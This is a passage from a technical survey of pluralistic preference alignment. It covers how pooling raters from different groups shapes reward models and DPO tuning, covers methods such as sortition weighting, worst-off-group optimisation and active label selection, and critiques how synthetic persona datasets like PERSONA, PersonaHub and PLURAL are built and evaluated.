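Suppose a developer now has clean data from two groups who judged the same pair, a short answer and a long one. Group A supplies 60% of the raters and prefers the short answer 90% of the time. Group B supplies 40% and prefers it 20% of the time. Everyone judges the pair once. Pooled training sees a single stream of choices, in which the short answer wins

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

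of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gives the short answer a lead of $\ln(0.62/0.38)$, about 0.49.

| Whose choices the reward model fits | Short answer preferred | Score gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Group A only | 90% | 2.20 |
| Group B only | 20% | −1.39 |
| Both, pooled at 60:40 | 62% | 0.49 |
| Both, weighted equally | 55% | 0.20 |

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) derive a lower bound on how far a model tuned on pooled data falls short of what a group would want. This bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

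A group's influence on the pooled result depends on its share of comparisons, which can be quite different from its share of raters. If each member of B judged twice as many pairs as each member of A, the short answer would win half of the pooled comparisons and the gap would fall to zero. A few raters who judge many pairs can therefore undo balanced recruitment, unless the developer caps their contributions or weights each person equally.

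Weighting the groups equally narrows the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers, but the short answer still scores higher. Tuning then amplifies that gap. In the exact solution behind DPO, tuning multiplies the model's odds of giving the short answer by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. With a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.1, a common setting, and a starting model that gives each answer half the time, the tuned model gives the short answer in about 99% of replies with the pooled gap and about 88% with the equally weighted gap. Group B, which prefers the long answer four times out of five, would get it in only about 12% of replies even with equal weighting.

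Kirk and colleagues tested this problem with real ratings by letting samples of PRISM participants choose a favourite model and measuring how well it suited everyone else. Samples of 10 people were more likely than samples of 100 to pick a model that the population rated lower. All-male samples tended to pick models that suited other people less well. Among the Americans, 100 white participants seemed to choose slightly better for the population on average than a representative 100 did, but their choices left non-white people worse off. When shown beside three others, even the most popular model was the first choice of only 45% of the American sample.

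### Ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had everyone rate replies from the same pool, then examined models trained on the ratings. They recruited 1,095 people on Prolific: 563 in the US, 525 in Germany and seven who did not state a country. Each person rated five replies, in English or German, drawn at random from the pool of 1,761. Every prompt touched on gender. The replies came from an open model without safety filters, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, so the replies ranged from abusive to kind.

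Participants rated each reply for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, producing 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each reply, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

A regression then separated the effects of country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity. It estimated 70 demographic effects across the five qualities, and seven were significant. Chance alone would produce three or four significant effects at the usual 5% threshold, though several of the seven passed much stricter thresholds.

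| Raters compared | Quality | Odds ratio for a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Men with women | Toxicity | 0.82 |
| Men with women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 |
| Conservatives with liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 |
| Conservatives with liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 |
| Black with white raters | Sensitivity | 1.58 |
| Black with white raters | Emotional awareness | 1.44 |
| Aged 51–60 with aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 |

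The first result, which the paper words as men rating replies "18% less toxic", is an 18% reduction in odds, a smaller difference than the wording suggests. If a woman has a 50% chance of rating a reply above some point on the toxicity scale, a comparable man has a chance of about 45%. Whether raters lived in Germany or the US made no significant difference to any of the five ratings.

Ali and colleagues next used DPO to train seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on one group's ratings at a time. They used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison, and GPT-4o-mini scored the models' outputs. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white raters' judgements scored 0.046 higher on it than those trained on Black raters' judgements. Models trained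 on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. The paper describes these as differences of about five, five and three percentage points.

Changing the raters changed the models, consistently across seven of them. Conservative and Black raters had given higher scores for emotional awareness, and one plausible explanation for the direction of the change is that more generous ratings discourage cold replies less. But GPT-4o-mini judged the models' emotional awareness, and its standard may be closer to that of white liberals. Two experts checked 50 of its judgements and agreed with 85%, which doesn't settle whether Black or conservative users would find the models warmer.

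Technical choices had larger effects. The researchers combined conflicting toxicity ratings in five ways and trained models on each version.

| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them | −0.229 |
| Take the majority | −0.158 |
| Take the first rater's | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous replies | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than a majority vote did. Part of the advantage could come from having more examples, and the unanimous version must have been tiny, because raters disagreed on 85% of replies. But quantity is probably not the whole explanation, because averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves only one rating per reply, as a majority vote does. Unlike a majority vote, an average preserves the information that one person in three found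 a reply offensive.

The rating scale also affected toxicity, which fell by 0.242 with five-point ratings, 0.225 with three-point ratings and 0.198 with yes-or-no ratings. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging answers from the five-point one, and the yes-or-no version dropped neutral answers, so it also had less data. People who saw only two options might have answered differently.

In a final experiment, the researchers trained for low toxicity and high emotional awareness together. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, compared with 0.020 for group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. DPO trained on toxicity alone reduced it by 0.243, so adding the second goal made the improvement about a third smaller. A developer who focused only on recruiting the right people could easily lose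 more through a majority vote or a poor choice of algorithm than the recruitment had gained.

### Choosing raters by lottery

Developers often can't recruit new raters, but they can change how much each existing rater counts. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* borrows sortition from citizens' assemblies, which choose people by lot, subject to quotas that make the panel resemble the public. The paper's algorithm searches for a lottery over all panels that meet the quotas, and makes the chance of selection as large as possible for the person least likely to be selected.

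Take 60 members of group A and 40 of group B, and suppose the quotas require a panel of 20 with 10 from each. Every A member has a one-in-six chance of selection and every B member a one-in-four chance. The developer can draw one panel and train only on its members, which the paper calls a hard panel. Or the developer can keep everybody and weight each person by their chance of selection, a soft panel:

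$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_i q_i L_i$$

Here $k$ is the panel size, $q_i$ is person $i$'s chance of selection and $L_i$ is the average loss on that person's comparisons. Because $L_i$ is an average, a rater who made many comparisons counts no more than one who made few, if both have the same chance of selection. In the example, each group's weights add up to 10, so the soft panel gives the same result as the equally weighted row of the pooling table, 55% for the short answer. The paper proves that the soft objective equals the average of the hard one over all the panels the lottery could draw.

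The researchers applied this to PRISM, with quotas for the US adult population on seven attributes: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members. They turned every difference in PRISM's scores, however small, into a preference pair and used DPO to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They included PRISM's own representative US sample in the comparison.

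They judged the results using 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in a separate project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers five times per question. The win rates below are for the 8-billion-parameter models.

| Training data | Raters | Preference pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | First; beat full PRISM 61.8% of the time |
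| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | Second; lost to the hard panel 57.6% of the time |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | Third; beat full PRISM 52.0% of the time |
| Full PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | Fourth |
| No preference training | – | – | Last |

The order was the same at all three model sizes, and the advantage of panels grew with size. The researchers conclude that representative raters bring a model closer to the values of a representative public.

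The soft panel supports that conclusion, but its advantage over unweighted training is small. The hard panel's larger win is harder to attribute to representativeness. Training on the soft panel optimizes, on average, the same objective with ten times the data, so the two should have finished close together if representation were the main cause. Instead, the trained models ranked in order of dataset size, with the smallest first. All of them received the same number of updates, so the hard panel's model was trained on each pair about 20 times and the full PRISM model only twice. The researchers partly addressed this by shortening the training on the small datasets until the models had changed by similar amounts. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank a little. An unrepresentative panel of 145 people would have been a more direct test, but none of the five conditions included one.

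Although the panel's quotas were American, only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's US studies, and 27 came from the UK. A British Christian of the right age and education can fill an American quota without holding typical American views. The researchers accepted this because even a pool as large as PRISM's had too few Americans with the necessary mix of seven attributes.

### Training for the worst-off group

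Reweighting still produces an average, and in the pooling example that average favours the short answer. Chakraborty and colleagues replace the average with a rule from egalitarian ethics, under which a society should do as well as possible by its worst-off members. They fit a separate reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$ and look for the language model $p$ that solves

$$\max_{p} \; \min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D(p, p_{\text{start}})$$

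where $D$ measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected score under the current model, then updates the model to raise that group's score. Once another group becomes the worst off, the updates switch to that group.

The method uses rater identifiers but does not need demographic labels. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits each model on the choices of the raters assigned to it, and repeats. This groups raters who choose alike, whatever their age or ethnicity. The developer has to set the number of groups beforehand.

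In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the training data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary pooled training produced reviews that were positive and long. Optimising for the worst-off group produced reviews that were positive and short, which satisfied both groups because the two preferences are compatible.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model, and two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4 with contrasting instructions. With equal groups, a single reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%. This is worse than guessing, so the reward model had learned to favour answers that the minority tended to reject. Most of the fall occurred by a ratio of two to one, when accuracy for the minority was 49%.

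Chakraborty and colleagues then compared tuned models with the original Tulu model on 50 test instructions. For one pair of groups, the model trained on pooled data with a ten-to-one majority won 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The model trained with the worst-off objective won 57.5% and 60%. Results for two other pairs were similar. With only 50 instructions, differences of two or three points mean little, but the minority's win rate rose by 10 to 15 points in all three pairs, while the majority's fell little or not at all.

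Results that good depend on there being an answer both groups like. In the pooling example there are only two answers and the groups want opposite ones, so one group is worse off whichever answer the model gives. The objective then has a problem that the experiments don't expose, because preference pairs fix the gap between two answers' scores within a group but not where the group's zero lies. If the long answer scores zero for both groups, the short answer scores 2.20 for A and −1.39 for B. B is worse off whenever the model gives the short answer, so under this objective the model should never give it. If each group's scores are centred on zero instead, at ±1.10 for A and ±0.69 for B, the model should give each answer half the time. The same preferences therefore lead to different models, and a developer has to decide what counts as equally well off before the algorithm can find the worst-off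 group.

The groups in these experiments were also more clearly divided than real groups usually are, since real people rarely split into two groups that each follow a single rule. GPT-4 simulated each rater by following one of two instructions, and the algorithm assigned every rater to the correct group within four rounds.

### Whom to ask for more comparisons

The latest work, *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), addresses the same concern at an earlier stage, when a developer can afford only some human judgements and must let a model supply the rest. The model predicts some people's choices better than others', so the training data is worse for the people it predicts badly. The paper proposes a way to decide which person to ask about which pair.

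Suppose a small model predicts a 90% chance that a certain person will prefer the short answer. Three stronger models make their own predictions. If they also average 90%, the expected squared error of the small model's label is 0.09, and asking the person would achieve little. If they average 50%, the expected error is 0.41. The value of asking is then roughly

$$\text{gain} \approx \frac{s}{M} \times w \times (U + \varepsilon)^{\rho - 1}$$

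Here $s$ is that expected error, $M$ is the number of pairs per person, $w$ is any extra importance the developer gives the person's group, and $U$ measures how accurate the person's labels already are, from 0 to 1. The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the formula stable. When $\rho$ is 1, the last factor disappears and only total accuracy counts. When $\rho$ is −5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, as in the main experiments, a person at 0.80 gets about 1.6 times the weight of a person at 0.90. The algorithm selects the most valuable question to ask, updates that person's accuracy and repeats.

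The formula separates how much a person's preferences matter from how hard they are to predict. A tutoring company, for example, may care most about pupils who like guided questions, even if a model already predicts their choices well. Ding and colleagues show that these two reasons for asking someone more questions compete. When they doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of people, that tenth received over a third of the questions, and its label accuracy rose by 9 to 10 percentage points at the expense of everyone else. When they also set $\rho$ to −5, some of the questions went back to people with poor labels, and the favoured group's gain fell to about 4 points.

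With human labels for 20% of comparisons, the method recovered 75% to 86% of the average improvement that labelling every comparison would have brought to the trained model. In the main comparison of methods, the strongest rival recovered 50% to 59%. The choice of questions affected the trained model much more than the choice of priorities did. On the two datasets where the researchers varied the priorities, four different settings changed the model's accuracy for people in the training data by at most 0.13 percentage points, while the method beat random questioning by at least 0.37 points. Favouring a group when buying labels may therefore not produce a model that noticeably favours it.

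In these experiments, the researchers hid labels in existing datasets and revealed them on request instead of asking people new questions. The training runs used invented personas with synthetic preferences. Thirteen people ranked a sample of the trained models' replies, placing the method about level with full labelling, but they judged how well each reply suited a written persona, not how much they liked it themselves.

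### How much demographics explain

Quotas and group weights help most when people in a group choose alike, as they do in the pooling example. Whether a rater belongs to A or B accounts for half of the variance in raters' choices, because one group nearly always picks the short answer and the other usually rejects it.

Group membership explains little of the variation in ratings in Ali and colleagues' study. If two groups are the same size and one has an even chance of giving a high rating, the odds ratios in the table imply that the difference between men and women accounts for about 0.2% of the variance in toxicity ratings. The largest effect, of age on helpfulness, accounts for less than 2%. People in the same group also disagreed a great deal. Within each gender, political and ethnic group, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity ratings was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement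 and 0 is chance. Zhang and colleagues found that people within the same country varied too, as each of their five national samples included people with every combination of the values they measured.

Individual histories contain more information, but it is uncertain how much of it training can use. Kirk and colleagues brought 530 PRISM participants back to test trained models and found that training on each person's own choices gave only a marginal gain over pooled training.

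A small average effect can hide large effects on particular questions. Ali and colleagues averaged over 1,761 replies, and a few of those may have split men and women sharply while most did not. Community Alignment's 2,582 shared prompts are the best public place to look for such splits. But ten raters split evenly into two groups make only five per group, and if four in one group and two in the other choose the same answer, the difference could easily be due to chance. Researchers will have to combine similar prompts or collect many more judgements on each prompt.

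## Building synthetic profiles and turning them into preference pairs

Real raters are expensive, and even Community Alignment has too few per prompt to compare most groups. Developers can avoid this shortage by inventing raters. A program generates profiles of fictional people, and a language model writes answers that each person would supposedly like or dislike. The resulting data look just like real people's judgements, but their value depends on where the profile details came from and whether anything besides the model's own assumptions supports the preference labels.

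### From a census record to a persona

The synthetic profiles in PERSONA were meant to resemble the US population. Ordinary census tables give the share of Americans who are over 70 and the share who earn more than $150,000, but often not the share who fit both descriptions. Castricato and colleagues therefore started from the American Community Survey's microdata, where each record holds one real person's answers.

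They built profiles by sampling attributes that seldom contradict one another. GPT-4 then checked each profile for contradictions, such as a child who earns hundreds of thousands of dollars. It rejected about 8.5% of the profiles, and the program drew replacements.

A complete record of one person should contain few such contradictions, so the need for a filter suggests that the researchers drew some attributes separately. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the method this way in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, and object that removing impossible profiles doesn't make the remaining combinations occur as often as they do in the real population.

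A filter can also remove profiles of real kinds of people whom GPT-4 finds implausible. Suppose 5% of profiles have unusual but genuine combinations of traits, and GPT-4 rejects 30% of these and 8.5% of all profiles. The unusual group then shrinks from 5% of the panel to 3.8%. Liu and colleagues found that models already tend to reduce such people to stereotypes, so the filter would remove some of the panel's most useful profiles.

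The next step added personality. The program drew scores for five broad traits, such as openness and agreeableness, using probabilities from a published personality questionnaire. It took core values, quirks and mannerisms from a hand-written list. Finally, GPT-4 filled in open-ended categories such as lifestyle.

A profile has up to 33 attributes. One published example is a 73-year-old woman born in the Philippines, a retired manager and a Democrat, who gardens and talks with her hands. Another is a ten-year-old girl in third grade, listed as unemployed and too young to have political views. It is unclear what her preferences could mean in a dataset built from controversial questions.

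*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) is more cautious. It draws its personas from a collection based on census statistics and excludes everyone under 18. It uses attributes only to shape each persona's routines, constraints and language, not as evidence of what the persona prefers. Preferences emerge later, in simulated interactions.

### What happens when a model fills in the traits

Letting a model invent traits can change the opinions of a whole panel. Li, Chen and colleagues tested this by sampling 1,000 people for each US state from census data on age, sex and race, then making more detailed versions of them. One version added measurable facts such as education and occupation, chosen from census categories. Another added subjective traits such as political affiliation, using a template method from PERSONA. In the most detailed version, a model wrote a free-form description.

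The researchers asked a model how each persona would vote in the 2024 presidential election. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and played the personas, the plain census profiles came closest to the real result. The simulated electorate moved further left as the model wrote more of the detail, until every state voted Democratic. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also shifted left, although the model had probably seen those results in training.

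The drift also appeared outside politics. The more detail the model wrote into the personas, the more often they chose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one that was worse for the environment, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. The researchers had no answers from real people for comparison, so the results show the direction of the shift but not the size of any error. The free-form descriptions also used many words like "love", "proud" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship.

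PERSONA is exposed to this problem because the census doesn't ask about religion, ideology or party. Castricato and colleagues found that their panel closely matched census figures, but that comparison can't show whether the added traits are skewed. For example, the panel could have the right number of 73-year-olds but too many or too few conservatives among them.

Written rules are one alternative to asking a model what is plausible. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion persona records with 1,290 fields each. For its synthetic records, a program samples from distributions based on outside sources, with explicit rules for which traits depend on each other and which are compatible. A researcher can read and correct these rules, which isn't possible with GPT-4's judgments. But few surveys measure more than a small fraction of the 1,290 traits in the same people, so many of the rules must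 be based on little evidence. In a separate test of 400 trials, the personas showed or correctly withheld an assigned behaviour 91.5% of the time. This test measures how closely personas follow their profiles, so a badly designed profile could still pass.

### Writing the preferred answer

Castricato and colleagues took their prompts from the opening messages that people had written for PRISM. They removed messages without a question mark or with fewer than five words, then those that GPT-4 classified as not divisive. This left 3,868 of the 8,011 messages.

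Prompts were paired with personas at random. In PRISM, older people asked more about elections, so a model trained on that data might learn to associate elections with older people's opinions. Random pairing prevents this, but it also produces some odd combinations of person and question.

GPT-4 then produced each preference pair in three steps:

1. It answered the prompt without seeing the persona. This generic answer became the rejected one.
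2. It read the persona and listed what would and would not appeal to that person in the generic answer.
3. It revised the answer accordingly, without mentioning any of the persona's attributes. The revision became the preferred answer.

Each of the 1,586 personas has 200 preference pairs, for a total of 317,200. Half are for training and half are for testing. The test pairs are split equally between prompts that also appear in the training data and prompts that don't.

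The instructions to GPT-4 introduced a serious flaw. They described every persona as someone who "prefers short answers" and required the revision to be shorter than the original. If GPT-4 followed this instruction, a reward model could get every label right by choosing the shorter answer, without using the profile. Even without the length rule, the data would have a similar weakness, because every pair consists of a generic rejected answer and a preferred revision.

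A developer could avoid this problem with the existing data, because about 79 personas on average received each training prompt. The developer could follow *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* and pair the revision for one persona with a revision of the same answer for another, so that both answers are short.

Even with better pairs, the labels could be wrong. Castricato and colleagues assumed that each persona would prefer its own revision. They checked this by having GPT-4 play the persona and choose between the two answers, and it picked the revision 96% of the time. But GPT-4 had also written both answers. If it wrongly associates retired Filipino women with a preference for advice centred on family, it will write that advice and then choose it when playing such a woman. The agreement rate would be just as high if these women did prefer such advice,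 so it can't show whether the label is correct.

The check can still catch revisions that fail by GPT-4's own standards. The researchers labelled the revision as preferred in every pair, so if the 96% holds across the whole dataset, about 12,700 labels conflict with GPT-4's own choices. They also compared GPT-4's choices with those of people playing the same personas, but these people were also imitating profiles.

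Dividing the work among several models removes part of the circularity. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one model to play the user, another to write answers and a third to add realistic noise to the user's messages. The model that writes an answer doesn't also give the feedback on it. The feedback is still a model's guess about what someone with that profile would want, and models trained on similar text may share stereotypes.

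Invented preferences can also be too predictable. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow users' preferences over long conversations, using preferences that GPT-4.1 generated from invented profiles. They asked for preferences that were related to the persona but unique, because a model can guess a generic one, such as disliking fast food, without having learned anything about the user. Castricato and colleagues' published instructions to GPT-4 don't include this requirement, so their pairs may leave out users whose preferences aren't obvious from their profiles, such as a gardener who is tired of hearing about gardens.

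### A billion personas and no population

PersonaHub, the collection that *Tulu 3* used to vary its training prompts, is far larger than PERSONA and has a different purpose. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) gave a language model web texts and asked who was likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. For a guideline on injections for children, the model generated a paediatric nurse who gives injections and keeps children comfortable. Most of the personas are one or two sentences long.

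Some people rarely show up in web text, so the researchers also asked the model who might have a close relationship with each persona. For the nurse, it suggested a chronically ill child, a colleague and a supplier of medicines. The researchers repeated this for six rounds, then removed near-duplicates by comparing wording and meaning, which left just over a billion personas.

The method suits Ge and colleagues' aim of varied prompts, but it can't show how common any kind of person is. The web over-represents some people, and removing duplicates discards most of the remaining information about how common each kind is. If ten thousand pages yield nearly the same nurse and one page yields a lighthouse keeper, the collection may end up with one of each. A random sample from PersonaHub therefore contains a wide range of characters but isn't a cross-section of the public.

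*Synthia* (2025) generates personas from the posts of individual users of Bluesky, a social network. It excludes accounts with fewer than 100 posts over two years, because the model tended to invent details when it had too little text, and accounts with more than 1,000, because their posts exceeded the amount of text the model could read. The resulting personas are based on real people, but only on moderately active, English-speaking Bluesky users.

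### Starting from real survey answers

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) takes its respondents from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries using nationally representative samples. A model still writes the scenarios and answers, but a real person's survey response determines which answer counts as preferred.

The researchers first put related survey questions back into their original groups, which gave 59 groups. For example, the survey asks about the importance of family, work and leisure together, and the three answers show a person's priorities better than any one of them. Two researchers then looked for groups about how people ought to live, rather than about personal habits or the state of the world. They agreed on 79.7% of the groups. They kept the 35 groups that either had picked, then reviewed the others and kept six more, for a total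 of 41.

To limit the cost, they selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matched to the national population on sex, age and education. Matching on these attributes doesn't guarantee a match on values. If half of a country holds some view, the share in a random sample of 100 will typically be between about 40% and 60%, and matching on demographics narrows that range only a little when people in the same demographic group disagree.

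For each respondent and question group, a language model received the person's demographics, the questions and the answers. It wrote five everyday dilemmas, each with a preferred answer that followed the respondent's values and a rejected answer that argued for a different position. For a respondent who had put family above work, a dilemma might involve a parent asking whether to accept a promotion that means long hours away from home. A second prompt then expanded each short answer into an assistant-style reply that kept the same position.

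Both answers take a firm side and go through the same expansion, so length and polish should be less predictive of the label than in PERSONA. The researchers also chose at random among models from OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, which makes it harder for one model's tendencies to dominate. They report roughly 500,000 pairs, but the 2,000 respondents, 41 groups and five pairs per group they describe make 410,000, and the sizes of the national training sets are consistent with the lower figure.

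### Checking what survived the conversion

A story written from a survey answer could easily lose the respondent's values or replace them with national clichés. Agarwal and colleagues read 50 examples and judged that 98% followed the survey answers. They also found a few strange details, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

They next tested whether differences between countries survived. They took 500 respondents from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe and trained a simple classifier to predict each respondent's country from the original survey answers. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

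They then represented each generated answer as a list of numbers, subtracted the rejected answer's numbers from the preferred answer's, and averaged the differences for each respondent. A classifier could still identify a respondent's country from these averages 78.0% of the time. The subtraction cancels local details that appear in both answers, such as the name of a city, but not details that tend to appear only in preferred answers, so some of the classifier's accuracy may come from those details.

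The researchers also measured how far apart respondents within each country were before and after the conversion. The two distributions of distances differed by only about 5% of the average distance, so the generated data didn't treat all Indians or all Brazilians as one typical person.

This doesn't establish that respondents kept their own values. If the program had mixed up the respondents within each country, the distribution of distances would be exactly the same. A stricter test would check whether two people who were far apart in the survey were also far apart in the generated data.

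### How much of the gain comes from the country

Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the five countries. They tested the models against GLOBE, an older study of about 17,300 middle managers, which scored 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions such as assertiveness. Each model answered 100 dilemmas per dimension, and GPT-5 Mini rated the answers from 1 to 7. The error for a country is

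$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{d=1}^{9} \left| m_d - c_d \right|$$

where $m_d$ is the model's average rating on dimension $d$ and $c_d$ is the country's GLOBE score. Training reduced the error by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India, compared with the untrained model. Telling the untrained model which country the user came from reduced it by only 1.4% to 6.3%.

GLOBE's managers do not represent the general public, but using a separate study makes it less likely that the models merely learned to reproduce the survey. The gain was smaller for other models. The error fell by 6% to 7% for two versions of Qwen trained on the Brazilian data.

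The five trained models were also rather alike. On the same scale, the average distance is 0.494 between two countries' GLOBE profiles but only 0.089 between two of the trained models, so DPO kept about 18% of the variation between countries. Training the models to imitate the preferred answers kept 23% after one pass through the data and 30% after two, so the data contain more national variation than DPO preserved.

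Because the countries' models are so similar, most of the Indian model's headline 27.7% gain may come from something all five training sets share rather than from anything specific to India. The Indian model's error is 0.943, compared with 1.304 for the untrained model. If another country's model differs from the Indian model by the average 0.089, its error against India's profile can be at most 1.032, which is still 21% below the untrained model's. Scoring each country's model against the other countries' profiles would show how much of the gain is specific to India.

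Human evaluators did notice a difference. The researchers asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of values in their country. Against the untrained model, the estimated chance of choosing PLURAL's answer was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, but the Brazilian result was not statistically significant. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, it was 62% in India and 52% in Brazil, and only the Indian result was significant.

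These figures probably overstate how visible the difference would be in ordinary use, because the evaluators saw only dilemmas from the 36 on which the two models' automatic ratings differed most. The evaluators were mostly young men in India and Brazil. They also judged what was typical of their country, which may not be what they would want from an assistant. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony, but that they personally cared more about individual expression.

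### A fair test against PersonaHub?

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the survey answers mattered by building a comparison dataset for India from PersonaHub. They selected about 1,300 personas whose descriptions contained the word "India" and applied the same two steps, generation and expansion.

| Training data | Pairs | Error for India | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.304 | – |
| PersonaHub | About 5,000 | 1.213 | −7.0% |
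| PLURAL, random subset | About 5,000 | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| PLURAL, all Indian data | 18,096 | 0.943 | −27.7% |

The comparison used about 5,000 pairs from each source, so the fair contrast is between 7.0% and 18.1%. The 27.7% figure also reflects a larger dataset. PLURAL's advantage at equal size is substantial, especially since its pairs came from only 100 respondents.

But the two datasets differ in their topics as well as in whether real people supplied the values. PLURAL's model also received 41 groups of survey questions, chosen because they concern how people ought to live. PersonaHub's model received only a short persona description and could write about anything it suggested. The topics alone may explain part of the gap, and all five national training sets share them. The word filter is also crude, since it could select a British historian of India and miss a shopkeeper in Chennai.

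To distinguish these explanations, a developer could give a model PLURAL's survey questions with the same demographics and have it invent the answers. If training on the invented answers worked nearly as well as training on the real ones, the benefit would come mostly from the choice of questions, whereas a much worse result would mean it came mostly from the real answers.

### Grouping people by what they think

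PLURAL's training still groups people by country, although people in the same country disagree. *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas* (Li, Peris and colleagues, 2023) groups them by shared opinions instead. It uses OpinionQA, a collection of Pew survey data with 18,339 American respondents and 1,476 multiple-choice questions.

Their method, collaborative filtering, is best known from film recommendations. It converts each answer to a number between 0 and 1, such as 0 for "worry a lot" and 1 for "not worry at all". It then finds a list of 16 numbers $u_i$ for each person and $q_j$ for each question, choosing them to minimise

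$$\sum_{(i,j)} \big( u_i \cdot q_j - r_{ij} \big)^2$$

where $r_{ij}$ is person $i$'s answer to question $j$, and the sum covers only questions that the person answered. To predict an answer, the method multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. With lists of two numbers, a person at (0.9, 0.2) and a question at (0.8, 0.5) would give 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82, close to "not worry at all". People who answer alike get similar lists, even if they answered partly different questions.

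The researchers divided people into six clusters by their lists. The clusters differ in party, race and education, but each contains a mixture of people. They then trained a small network to convert a person's list into a signal that steers a language model's answers, and tested it on answers that they had held back. These are the results for the smallest model, GPT-Neo 1.3B:

| Information about the person | Trained on survey answers | Correct predictions |
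|---|---|---|
| None | No | 32.5% |
| 13 demographic traits in the prompt | No | 33.4% |
| Five related answers in the prompt | No | 33.8% |
| Average list for the person's party | Yes | 55.2% |
| Average list for the person's opinion cluster | Yes | 55.6% |
| The person's own list | Yes | 60.0% |

Across four models, a person's own list improved on the best prompting method by 57% to 77% in relative terms. This is the paper's main result, but most of the gain comes from training on survey answers, which the prompting methods didn't do. Party averages trained in the same way scored only 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points below opinion clusters.

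Six groups based on opinions therefore have little advantage over six groups based on party, at least for predicting answers to questions like Pew's, many of which are political. Treating people as individuals helped more, adding another four to eight points, but it needs data from each person. For people absent from the training data, accuracy was about 40% after one answer, 51% to 55% after 20, and 53% to 59% after 100.

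The study predicts survey answers and doesn't build preference pairs. A developer could apply the same method to raters' choices between answers if enough raters had judged the same prompts. The profiles would then be based on raters' behaviour instead of a model's predictions about what a retired manager likes. But a list of 16 numbers is hard for a person to read or correct, and a developer can't paste it into an ordinary system prompt.

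### What researchers disclose about their personas

In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 63 papers on language models and personas from leading conferences between 2023 and 2025, and found five persona formats. Some personas are first-person statements, such as "I am a woman. I have 2 kids", and some are instructions to the model, such as "You are a person from New York City". Others state a preference, such as loving Disney World. The last two formats take personas from real conversations or from survey-style records, and the reviewers give PERSONA as an example of the latter.

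The format affects how realistic an experiment is. Few users introduce themselves to a chatbot with a list of demographic traits, but many reveal something about themselves over a conversation. The review found that 60% of the studies used interactions unlike normal use. Most of the studies that used conversation data relied on versions of one older dataset, PersonaChat, so such data aren't automatically better.

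Only 35% of the papers discussed whether their personas were representative. In 43%, the target was an undefined "general population", which makes the question almost impossible to answer. Batzner and colleagues propose a checklist with six headings. Applied to PERSONA, it gives a mixed result:

| Heading | Question | PERSONA |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Is the task clear? | Yes: testing how well models adapt to people who disagree, though not in any particular field |
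| Population | Whom do the personas represent? | The US population, with at least one child among the published examples |
| Data source | How did the researchers make them? | From census records, a personality questionnaire, hand-written lists and GPT-4, but the example profiles don't mark which trait came from where |
| Ecological validity | Do they match the population? | Closely on census attributes; unknown for combinations with the added traits |
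| Ecological validity | Do the interactions resemble real use? | Partly: real people wrote the prompts, but a program assigned them to personas at random |
| Reproducibility | Can others repeat the work? | Largely: the data, benchmark and main prompts are public |
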